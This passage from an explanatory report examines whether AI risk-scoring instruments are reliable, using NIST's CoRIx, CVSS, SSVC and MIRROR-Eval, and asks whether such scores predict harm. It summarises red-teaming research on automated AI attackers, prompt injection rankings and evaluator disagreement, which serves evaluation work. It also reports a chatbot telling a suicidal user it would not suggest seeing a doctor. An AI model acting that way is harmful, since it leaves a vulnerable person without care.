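| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming, annotators' answers | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red-teaming, red-teamers' answers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red-teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

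The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists only eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores behind it come from small samples. The rule still made this unreliable result the overall score. The red-teamers' work had no effect, and their combined result could have risen from 3.39 to 6.29 without changing the overall score.

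Averaging at the lower levels of the score can still hide problems. In field testing, the travel adviser scored 7.41 for superfluous information, yet its overall score was 2.88. Superfluous information is a minor fault, but averaging would dilute a serious one in the same way. The red-teamers' part of the score is the average of two answers, one on how many attacks succeeded and one on how relevant the application's replies were. If 10 means that every attack succeeded, an application that failed against every attack but gave perfectly relevant replies would score only 5 on this part.

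The violation rate also depends on how NIST counts uncertain answers. Before calibration, annotators answered the question about guardrail violations 741 times, with 185 yes, 445 no and 111 "unable to determine". The rate is 25% if the uncertain answers count as no, 29% if NIST leaves them out, and 40% if they count as yes. The calibrated answers are all definite, with 49 yes (18%) and 218 no, which makes them easier to score but doesn't show that they are more accurate.

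NIST matched its questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after testing, and now plans to do this while designing the questions. It is also exploring weights for different answers and ways to show uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty, and they list formal validation of CoRIx as future work. Mark Przybocki of NIST says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance.

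The ARIA red-teamers attacked the applications, not CoRIx. A follow-up event in October 2024 came closer to testing an instrument. According to Kennedy and colleagues, organisers chose participants from the pilot's 30 top scorers and asked them to attack AI office software and judge how useful NIST's own risk categories were for the job. NIST could go further by giving red-teamers the CoRIx rules and asking them to get a low score for an application they know is bad.

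### Can other people reproduce the findings?

Anyone can check the arithmetic for hazards A and B and get the same answer. Findings that depend on how people or AI models behave are harder to reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reliable, reproducible results, and warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

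Testers can miss a weakness by chance. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) analyses 400 automated attacks on the same vulnerable system. One AI model fully broke in on 85% of its runs and another on 56%. At the lower rate, a single run would miss the weakness 44% of the time, while three independent runs would all miss it only 9% of the time. The less successful model also took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so repeating its attacks could reveal more weaknesses.

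The instructions given to testers can also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the 45 versions to launch 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often with very general or very specific instructions than with moderately specific ones. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The last two results are less certain, because the five original sets of instructions differed in many other ways and human red-teamers might respond differently. If they hold, test designers face a dilemma, because definitions that should make scoring more consistent would also make attacks less successful.

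Results also vary with how they are scored. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two older AI models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks.

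Two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference. One of them flagged 34 responses from the newer model that the human did not, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. When one evaluator rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. The human labels came from one researcher, so they are only a reference point. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

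Two teams can also count attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack method got a single try per request, while another got 392 and was counted as successful if any of them worked. An attack that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

An evaluator can make two systems look different even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the evaluator is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of the real successes on one system and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the real successes on the other system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, it reports 46%.

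Testers who attack a scoring form can avoid most of these problems by publishing both versions of the file, the size of change they had decided to count as a failure, and every score, including those from attacks that didn't work.

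## How does a test result lead to a better scoring criterion?

A test result improves a criterion only if the authors find out why assessors disagreed, repair that cause, and check the repair on new people and new cases. Teams often skip the check, including some that ran careful tests beforehand. The full cycle has seven steps:

1. Find the items with the most disagreement.
2. Read the reasons that assessors wrote beside their scores.
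3. Decide what caused the disagreement, and interview the assessors if their notes don't settle it.
4. Choose a repair that matches the cause.
5. Test the new version with new assessors, on cases that played no part in the revision.
6. Rescore old cases to see which ratings move.
7. Publish the new version with a number, a list of changes and the reasons for them.

The first step needs more than a list of coefficients. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked professional users of CVSS where an attacker has to be to exploit certain software flaws. For one flaw, about 70% answered "network" and 30% "local", and the agreement coefficient was 0.33. For another, about 60% answered "network" and nearly 30% "adjacent", yet the coefficient was 0.75. It was higher even though users agreed no more on the second flaw, because it counts neighboring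 answers as partial agreement, and "adjacent" is next to "network" on the scale. Anyone who used the coefficients to rank questions by disagreement would have put the second flaw well down the list.

Once the authors have read the reasons, the choice of repair is often fairly obvious.

| What the assessors' reasons show | Repair |
|---|---|
| They understand a word differently | Reword the item |
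| They agree on the facts but not on the score that fits them | Add an anchor for that score |
| One accepts a written policy and another wants records | State the kind of evidence each score requires |
| They are answering different questions | Split the item |
| They can't explain why they chose 2 and not 3 | Merge the two points |
| Two scores fit the case equally well | Add a tie rule, such as "choose the higher" |
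| They want different things from the system | Record the disagreement openly and name whoever set the standard |

An item that comes last in a test probably owes part of that result to bad luck. If a form has 20 equally vague items, one will still come last, and it will probably do better next time even if its wording stays the same. A retest of a reworded item therefore needs a comparison group that scores the same new cases with the old wording.

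### Repairing "Is human oversight adequate?"

Suppose the city replaces the last item on its housing form with the question "Is human oversight adequate?", scored from 0 (fully adequate) to 4 (absent). Eight officials independently score 12 files. Two officials choose the same score about 70% of the time on the other items, but only 31% of the time on this one. (All figures in this example are invented.) Their notes on the tool that ranks housing applicants show why they disagree.

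| Score | Officials | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Staff make the final decision |
| 1 | 2 | A manager signs every list |
| 3 | 3 | Staff have two minutes per applicant |
| 4 | 1 | No record that anyone has ever changed the order |

All eight officials could be right about the facts. Some considered whether staff have the power to overrule the ranking, and others considered whether staff would notice a mistake. Some accepted a procedure as evidence, while one wanted a record of what staff had done. The word "adequate" also left each official to decide how many missed mistakes the city should tolerate.

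The city splits the item in two and says what evidence counts.

| New item | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 4 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff overrule the ranking? | The caseworker can | Only a manager can | Nobody can | The written procedure and a demonstration |
| Do staff notice wrong rankings? | They catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors | They catch 10 to 17 | They catch fewer than 10, or nobody has run the test | The test report |

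The city drops scores 1 and 3 because the officials had no consistent way to tell neighbouring scores apart. It adds a tie rule that officials score the group handling the most applications when only some of a department's caseworkers can overrule the ranking. An official who finds no test report enters a 4 and writes "no evidence", so readers can distinguish an untested safeguard from one that failed.

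The city council chooses the passing score, because rewording the criterion can't settle whether 18 out of 20 is good enough when a missed error might lead to a family losing its home. The council also publishes the objection of a tenants' group that wanted 20 out of 20.

Splitting an item can also change its weight. Two items worth up to 4 points each would count for twice as much as the original, so more tools would reach High without being any riskier. The city therefore adds only the higher of the two scores to the total. If it averaged them, a tool that staff have strong formal power to overrule would get a lower score even if they never notice anything wrong.

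Sixteen new officials then score 12 new files. Eight use the old item and eight use the new pair. The group with the old item agrees 36% of the time, so the new files are not much easier than the first set. The other group agrees 76% of the time on the score that counts. Part of that rise comes from having fewer scores to choose from, which makes chance agreement more likely. If officials used every score equally often, they would agree by chance 20% of the time with five scores and 33% with three. After correction for chance, the coefficient rises from 0.20 to 0.64, which is still a large improvement.

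Finally, two officials score 40 old files with both versions, so that a change of assessor isn't mistaken for an effect of the new wording. Seven tools move to another band, six of them from Medium to High. Five of those six move only because nobody has run the planted-error test. The city has to decide whether to send them all to outside review or first give the departments three months to run the test. It then publishes version 2 with the old and new wording, both agreement figures and the list of seven tools.

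### CVSS and the question users couldn't answer

Wunder and colleagues ran their survey in the winter of 2020–21, when CVSS was at version 3.1. Each of 196 users scored four flaws by choosing a value for each of eight metrics (the CVSS word for items). The researchers had already asked experienced users which metrics caused arguments, and they concentrated on three of those.

| Metric | Meaning in version 3.1 | How users split | Version 4.0 |
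|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's own security limits | About 60% "unchanged" and 40% "changed" on each of five flaws | Gone, with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems |
| User Interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | 76% "required" for one kind of website attack, 58% for another | "Required" split into "passive" and "active" |
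| Attack Vector | Where the attacker has to be | About 70–30, 60–40 and 60–30 on three flaws | Same four values, with a rule for choosing between "network" and "adjacent" |

Scope had the lowest agreement, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08 for the five flaws, barely above chance. One user said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The split hardly changed from flaw to flaw, which suggests that many users gave a habitual answer without really examining the case.

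The disagreement over User Interaction was more useful, because it pointed to a difference between two attacks. In both, the attacker gets malicious code to run in a victim's browser. In reflected cross-site scripting, the victim usually has to click on a malicious link. In stored cross-site scripting, the code is already on the website and runs for anyone who visits the page. The official examples for version 3.1 counted both as "required", since the victim still has to open the page, but 42% of users chose otherwise for the stored attack. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, separated the two in its specification for version 4.0, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), where most stored attacks are "passive" and reflected attacks are "active".

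Part of the problem was where the guidance was kept. Of the 196 users, 112 thought that the Availability metric covered access to data as well as the running of the affected component. According to the user guide, it covers only the running of the component, which 74 users knew. About 30% had never read the official documents. Users who consulted them while scoring tended to do better, whereas years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Wunder and colleagues therefore recommended putting fuller guidance into the online calculator, which 77% of users already had open when they scored.

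The comments also showed that at least one user worked backwards, choosing "physical" for the attacker's position because it produced the Low rating they thought the flaw deserved. Clearer wording won't stop someone from doing that. The flaw was a missing protective setting, and the researchers recommended that FIRST either explain how to score such weaknesses or exclude them from scoring.

Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of their original flaws again, and 68% of these users changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) were in a different severity band. Such frequent changes suggest that the questions were too vague for people to apply consistently.

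The dates don't support the idea that the study caused the changes. FIRST previewed version 4.0 in June 2023, two months before the paper appeared, and released it on 1 November. The problem with Scope was also already known. Wunder and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment that left Scope out because the group responsible for CVSS was arguing about it. According to Vulners, a software vulnerability database, FIRST retired the metric because suppliers were confused about how to use it, which led to inconsistent scores. The researchers and FIRST were probably responding to the same complaints, although some members of the group may have heard about the survey earlier.

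Other changes addressed validity more than agreement. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the old Attack Complexity metric lowered the score equally for two different obstacles. An attacker might have to defeat a security defence, which takes skill, or repeat an attack until the timing works. Even if all users had rated both "high", their scores would not have shown the difference. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for each obstacle.

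There is little evidence yet on whether version 4.0 has made scoring more consistent. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of consistency, still used version 3.1. In the AIVSS test of threats to AI payments, Aviv and colleagues used the newer metrics but had no group scoring with the old ones for comparison. Users may also disagree about how to apply the replacement for Scope, because they now rate three kinds of harm to other systems and still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

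### SSVC's pilot and its ten repairs

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a way to decide how urgently an organisation should deal with a flaw. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed it as an alternative to CVSS. An analyst answers a few questions, called decision points, and follows the matching branches of a tree to a recommendation, such as patching immediately or waiting for scheduled maintenance.

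*Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes how CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre for software flaws, tested its own draft. Six analysts judged nine flaws, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation using it, and wrote down the evidence for every answer. They all worked from the same information sheet, because people who disagreed in informal trials had often been picturing different situations. The analysts first worked alone, then met to discuss their differences and could amend their answers.

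The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient for more than two assessors, and the widest gap between two analysts on any one flaw.

| Decision point | Kappa | Widest gap | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is anyone using the flaw? | 0.81 | 1 step of 2 | Counted existing attack tools as proof that an attack is possible, and moved the question to the start |
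| Technical impact | 0.68 | 1 of 1 | Clarified what counts as "total" control of a system |
| Exposure: how easily can attackers reach the system? | 0.48 | 1 of 2 | Made "small" exposure lower the priority further |
| Value of the supplier's portfolio | 0.26 | 1 of 1 | Removed it and added a question on the flaw's usefulness to attackers |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | Clarified that the failure of any one essential function counts, and added advice on finding the facts |
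| Impact on safety | 0.12 | 2 of 4 | Added advice on finding the facts |

Agreement on the final recommendation was also low, at 0.23 for suppliers and 0.30 for users. Strong agreement about exploitation did not make up for weak agreement elsewhere in the tree.

Most of the fixes suit the problems that prompted them. The analysts had made very different background assumptions when answering the questions about safety and mission, so the team told future analysts what to look up. It found no clear way to fix the portfolio question and dropped it. The change to exposure, however, alters how much an answer counts rather than how analysts choose it, so some priorities could fall even if analysts disagreed as often as before.

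Five of the six analysts had written the system, and CERT/CC acknowledges that this probably inflated agreement. It also calculated the figures after the meeting, by which time analysts had been able to amend their answers. The sixth analyst, who was new to the system, exposed two assumptions that the other five shared but had not written down. A few more newcomers would probably have found others.

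The team made about ten changes and explained them unusually well in its notes, including the questions it tried and rejected. But it did not repeat the agreement test, so the notes can't show that analysts agree more on the new wording.

### Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool

Medical reviewers have tested a replacement for one of their assessment tools. In 2008 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, introduced a tool for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. Savović and colleagues evaluated it in 2014 through focus groups and an online survey. The tool's 2019 successor, RoB 2, breaks each broad judgement into narrower "signalling questions" and derives a suggested rating from the answers.

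Splitting a vague question into parts did not guarantee that assessors agreed. In 2020, Minozzi and colleagues had assessors apply RoB 2 independently and found low reliability. A second study led by Minozzi, published in 2022, found that reliability improved when assessors had written instructions for applying the tool. Splitting a question helps only if assessors also know how to answer each part for the trials they are assessing.

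### Approving a definition and applying it

Outside experts can also vote on a rubric's wording. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a vote for MIRROR-Eval, a test of how chatbots respond to simulated users who are thinking about or planning suicide. Six experts marked each of 24 definitions "agree" or "disagree". Five definitions covered the user's level of risk, three covered how well the chatbot recognised it, and 16 covered helpful or harmful behaviour.

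The researchers summarised the votes with the content validity index, which has two forms:

Index for one item = experts who agree ÷ all experts

Index for a set of items = average of the item indices

They required a score of at least 0.80 for an item and 0.90 for a set. With six experts, an item passes if at least five agree. The sets scored 0.90 for risk levels, 0.94 for recognition and 0.95 for behaviour. The risk-level score represents 27 of 30 votes, and one vote fewer would have lowered it to 0.87, below the required 0.90.

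Two definitions, "early signs" and "substituting professional care", failed with four votes out of six. For "early signs", the experts disagreed about the boundary between ordinary distress and a warning of suicide risk. Liao and colleagues updated the rubric in response to the experts' comments but report no second vote.

The index does not correct for chance agreement, so six people tossing coins would pass an item 11% of the time. A bigger weakness is that people can approve a definition and still apply it differently. All eight officials in the housing example might agree that adequate oversight means "a person can prevent serious mistakes", yet give the same tool scores anywhere from 0 to 4. In the MIRROR-Eval validation, an AI model, GPT-5.4, scored all 960 conversations, and the experts did not score any.

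One of those conversations shows how a definition can be read in more than one way. Under the published rubric, a chatbot substitutes for professional care if it claims to replace that care or actively discourages the user from seeking it, but not if it merely fails to suggest it. In this conversation, a chatbot told an elderly user that it would not tell them to see a doctor right then and was just there to listen. The AI judge marked this as a substitution for care. One clinician might agree, while another might call it a failure to refer, which the rubric excludes. The vote on the definition doesn't measure how often clinicians would disagree on cases like this.

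The contested item also affects the results. Among companion apps, the behaviour it covers rose from 2.02 instances per conversation when users had suicidal thoughts to 5.77 when they had plans, the largest increase for any harmful behaviour. It made up about 30% of all the harmful behaviour that the judge recorded for those apps at the planning stage. The main finding holds without the item, because the companion apps would still average 13.4 harmful instances per conversation at that stage, compared with fewer than 1.5 for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Any team with a disputed item can recalculate its results without that item in a few minutes.

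A proper reliability test would take longer. Liao and colleagues could have several clinicians independently score the same 60 conversations with the updated rubric, then compare the clinicians' scores with one another and with the AI judge's.

### How a revision can mislead

The easiest way to raise an agreement score is to delete the items people disagree about. In the SSVC pilot, the average kappa for the six decision points was 0.42. Without the questions on safety and mission it would have been 0.56, although analysts would not have agreed any more often. The average is only a rough guide, because the questions had different numbers of options. CERT/CC kept both questions. Without them, the decision tree would not have covered whether a flaw could injure someone. The revised Australian tool no longer has a separate rating for AI's influence on decisions, so its developers need to check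 that assessors still catch that risk elsewhere. Before deleting an item, developers should list the cases that assessors would have missed without it.

Training can hide a fault in the scale. If FIRST had taught every CVSS user to score both stored and reflected attacks as "required", it would have been harder to notice that the old scale did not distinguish visiting a page from clicking a malicious link. Authors should ask new users for their objections to an instrument before training them, because trained users may stop objecting.

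A revised rubric may also fit the test cases too closely. Suppose a housing file contains medical records, and officials disagree about how sensitive they are. The city adds a rule that medical records score 3, and the officials all agree when they score the same file again. But the rule doesn't cover police records, so they disagree again when a file contains those. CERT/CC guarded against this at the draft stage by refining its questions on four flaws and testing them on nine others. Its later changes drew on those nine, so a fair test of version 1 would need a third set.

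The last danger is that scores from before and after the revision no longer mean the same thing. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 113 flaws had an average score of 6.37 (Medium) under CVSS version 2 and 7.55 (High) under version 3. A manager who compared last year's average with this year's without checking the version would think the network had become more dangerous.

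FIRST tried to limit this problem in version 4.0. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare them, and ranked the groups with the method used to rank chess players. Five of the more than 30 members of its CVSS group then marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and FIRST averaged their choices. The bands kept their names and numerical ranges, so High begins at 7.0 as before, but an individual flaw can still change bands. Every full CVSS record therefore begins with its version number. The US database NVD supports versions 2.0, 3.x and 4.0, though it no longer scores new flaws under 2.0.

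When an organisation switches to a different instrument, it can't compare its new scores with its old ones. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted CVSS scores and SSVC recommendations into categories and found a kappa of about zero between them. The two can disagree without either being wrong, because CVSS rates severity and SSVC rates urgency, but an organisation that changes from one to the other has to start its records again. If it scores every new flaw both ways for the first year, it can see which differences come from the change of instrument.

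## Do the scores predict harm?

No published study seems to have tracked individual AI systems after they were given risk scores to see which ones later caused harm. So assessors can agree on a rating without anyone knowing whether it is right. For example, officials who fill in the city's revised housing form after reading the same report on planted errors will nearly all enter the same score. If those errors were easier to spot than real ones, the officials will all underestimate the risk.

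To find out whether its scores are right, the city would have to compare them with outcomes. It would need to define the harm, such as an eligible family losing a home because of a ranking error, and set a follow-up period, such as the first year of use. It would also have to follow tools at every score, because if it investigates only tools rated High, it will find harm only among them. The people who decide whether a tool caused harm should not know its score, since a High rating might make them search its records more thoroughly.

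### An example with 1,000 systems

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 AI systems for a year, and 20 of them cause serious harm. Suppose also that a risk assessment tool had flagged 16 of those 20 in advance, along with 98 of the other 980.

| | Caused serious harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful systems that the instrument flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless systems that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Even with these rates, only 14% of the flagged systems (16 of 114) cause harm. Harmless systems are so much more common that the 98 false alarms outnumber the 16 correct flags by about six to one.

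The flag is still useful. A flagged system is about 31 times as likely to cause harm as an unflagged one, and a regulator who reviewed all 114 flagged systems would find 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Overall accuracy would hide this, because the instrument classifies 898 systems correctly, fewer than the 980 that a form would get right by rating everything Low.

The 14% also depends on the base rate, the share of all systems that cause harm. If 200 of the 1,000 systems were harmful and the instrument worked just as well, it would flag 160 harmful systems and 80 harmless ones, so 67% of flagged systems would cause harm. A test that includes many known failures will therefore make a flag look more reliable than it is in everyday use.

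Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. (It is unrelated to calibration cases, which assessors use for practice.) If an instrument gives each of 100 systems a 10% chance of causing harm, about ten of them should cause harm. But if 2% of systems cause harm, a form that gave every system a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated and still wouldn't help anyone choose which ones to review. Most instruments can't be tested for calibration because their bands have no probabilities attached. The Australian draft could be tested because it attached probabilities to its likelihood levels.

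Twenty harmful systems are too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula for the number that researchers need:

Harmful cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin of error²

To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers need 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² = 61.5, or 62 harmful systems. If 2% of systems cause harm, they would have to follow about 3,100 systems to find that many. With only 20 harmful systems, the exact method in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives an interval from 56% to 94% for the same sensitivity. At the same 2% rate, the 43 assessments in the Australian pilot would probably have included one harmful system or none.

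### Why AI outcomes are hard to count

People often disagree about how much harm an AI system caused. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act, though ten incidents are too few for firm figures. Even small errors in judging outcomes matter when harm is rare. Suppose the judges wrongly judge 1% of the 980 harmless systems to be harmful. That adds about ten systems to the 20 harmful ones. The instrument will have flagged only about one of those ten, so its sensitivity would appear to be 57% instead of 80%.

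Incident records also miss many incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collision reports that companies must file in California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Some of the gap is unimportant because the media ignore minor collisions, but a researcher with only the database could not tell whether a low monthly count meant few incidents or little reporting.

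*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Incident counts also need to be compared with how much a tool is used. A housing tool that ranks 50,000 families has more chances to hurt someone than one that ranks 500, even if each ranking is equally safe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is growing much faster than incidents, but its incident index includes thwarted misuse and lawsuits as well as actual harm.

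Systems can also change after assessment. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a provider can alter a system without telling the organisation that uses it. The city might score a housing tool in January, and the provider might then change the model without the city knowing. If the tool harmed a family in July, the January score would not apply to the system that caused the harm. Researchers would need a log of updates and a new score after each major one.

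The hardest problem arises when people act on a correct rating. Suppose all 114 flagged systems in the example go to outside review, and the reviewers prevent harm from 12 of the 16 that would have caused it. Eight systems then cause harm, four flagged and four unflagged. Sensitivity appears to be 50%, and fewer than 4% of flagged systems cause harm. The instrument looks less accurate because reviewers used its ratings to prevent harm.

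Researchers could avoid this by hiding the scores from everyone who decides on safeguards, but hiding a High rating for a dangerous system would be hard to justify. Reviewers could instead record each fault they fix, and independent judges could decide which faults would probably have caused serious harm. This is more ethical, but it relies on another expert judgement instead of an observed outcome.

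### The closest comparisons so far

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared expert opinion with incident data on security risks in software built on language models. They help lead the project that publishes the OWASP list. About 29 practitioners scored the importance of each candidate risk, and the researchers separately ranked the risks by how often they appeared in 6,639 incidents. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement may have been no better than chance.

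The experts' top-ranked risk was prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, but it ranked 12th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences stop many of these attacks, so the experts could be right about the danger even though few incidents result. The experts ranked misinformation 13th, but it ranked second in the incident data, partly because the category overlaps with others and the AI models that sorted the incidents could not reliably tell them apart.

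Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because four other AI models did not sort the incidents any better. That supports their method of counting incidents but does not show whether the experts were right. The study also ranks types of risk rather than systems, and it does not track outcomes after scoring.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies' warnings to investors, rather than scores, anticipated later incidents. In 44.8% of the 1,901 incidents, a company involved had already disclosed that type of AI risk. In 50%, no company involved disclosed it either before the incident or in its next filing. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, the overall match was still about 45%, so companies' warnings matched their own incidents no better overall than chance. The match varied widely by risk type, however. Companies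 had disclosed the risk in 62% of system failures, compared with 54% after shuffling, but in only 1% of harms to society such as disinformation, compared with 29% after shuffling.

A company that warns about every risk will have warned about whatever goes wrong, so a fair test also has to count false alarms. This study can't count them because it starts from incidents. Datasets such as *RiskNet* (2026) can't test prediction either, because they label incidents with a risk level after the event.

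In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict a model's behavior, not the harm it causes. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from earlier ChatGPT conversations and used its rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior to forecast the rates in real use. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2.

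The researchers also compared their forecasts with a simple rule that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts beat the rule in 11 of the 20 categories but were no better on average. A risk instrument should also be compared with a simple rule. If rating every system that handles medical records "High" predicts harm as well as a long questionnaire does, the questionnaire adds nothing to the prediction.

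### Past incidents as test cases

Researchers can avoid following 3,100 systems by starting with harm that has already happened. They could collect 62 systems that caused serious incidents and several hundred similar ones with no known harm, then give assessors only the documents that existed before launch. From the results, they could estimate sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. They could not estimate what share of flagged systems cause harm in ordinary use, because they would have chosen the mix of cases themselves. Assessors might also recognise famous failures, and the test would miss harm that nobody reported.

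Past incidents can also help people think about new systems. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) discusses linking incidents to current deployments that carry the same risk. *RiskLens* automates this matching using 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. For an email marketing tool, it picked an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails. For the same tool, a simpler program that compared only the wording of descriptions picked an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge.

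The researchers had an AI model, GPT-4o, judge which program's choices were more relevant.

| Test | Comparisons | Share in which GPT-4o preferred RiskLens |
|---|---|---|
| Products outside the training data | 246 | 86.2% |
| Products from the following 20 months | 150 | 85.3% |
| After adding 13 features based on users' comments | 245 | 91.4% |

These percentages measure relevance, and even the test on later products did not check whether any of them went on to cause harm. GPT-4o judged the results and had also produced the relevance ratings that RiskLens learned from, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o's own ratings. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. The final test used new judging criteria that also came from users' comments, so the rise to 91.4% may not reflect better matching.

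The 21 people who tried RiskLens were graduate students and researchers familiar with AI. After using the software, they revised their plans and rated them higher than their first ones on all 11 qualities in the survey, including clarity and completeness. But the study had no control group and nobody independent rated the plans, so the extra time spent thinking could explain the higher ratings.

The same collection could support a limited prediction test. Assessors could score a sample of the 9,688 products collected up to October 2024, using only information available at that time. Researchers could then check which of the sampled products appear in the 1,688 incidents added later. Most probably would not, and journalists are less likely to notice a failure in an obscure product, so the sample would have to be large.

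### Forecasts by experts

Experts can estimate the chance of harm before any occurs. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour online workshop on AI-assisted malware. The experts learned that an attacker without AI had an estimated 25% chance of success, then considered five hacking tasks from a benchmark for AI models. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to write down a probability and their reasons, five minutes to discuss the group's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise their own. The 25% was a forecast too, and giving it to everyone may have pulled their estimates towards the same number.

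Forecasters can build a track record on questions that will be settled within months. The city could ask its experts how likely each housing tool is to produce at least one successful appeal by June, then check their calibration. If they are well calibrated, the city would have some reason to trust their judgement of similar tools, but much less reason to trust their estimates of rare disasters.

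### Risk models with steps that people can check

A risk model breaks a forecast into parts. For a housing tool with 1,000 applicants, the city might estimate that the tool ranks 5% of them too low, that staff miss 40% of these errors, and that appeals fail to correct half of the rest:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 families harmed

The city could test staff with planted errors and look up past appeals even before it knows how many families the tool harms. But accurate figures for each step can still give a wrong total, because staff may miss mainly the subtle errors, which families also find hard to prove. If appeals correct half of all errors but almost none of the subtle ones, the true total is closer to 20.

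In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues consider models of much larger dangers, mainly AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they compare two approaches. One estimates the damage from specific scenarios. The other, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that cause it.

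| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much harm will this kind of attack cause in a year? | How likely is the risk to cross a limit that requires action? |
| Structure | Number of attempts, chance of success at each step, size of the harm | Linked causes, including defences |
| Evidence | Past data for the baseline, then benchmarks and expert estimates of AI's effect | Expert estimates, revised as new evidence arrives |
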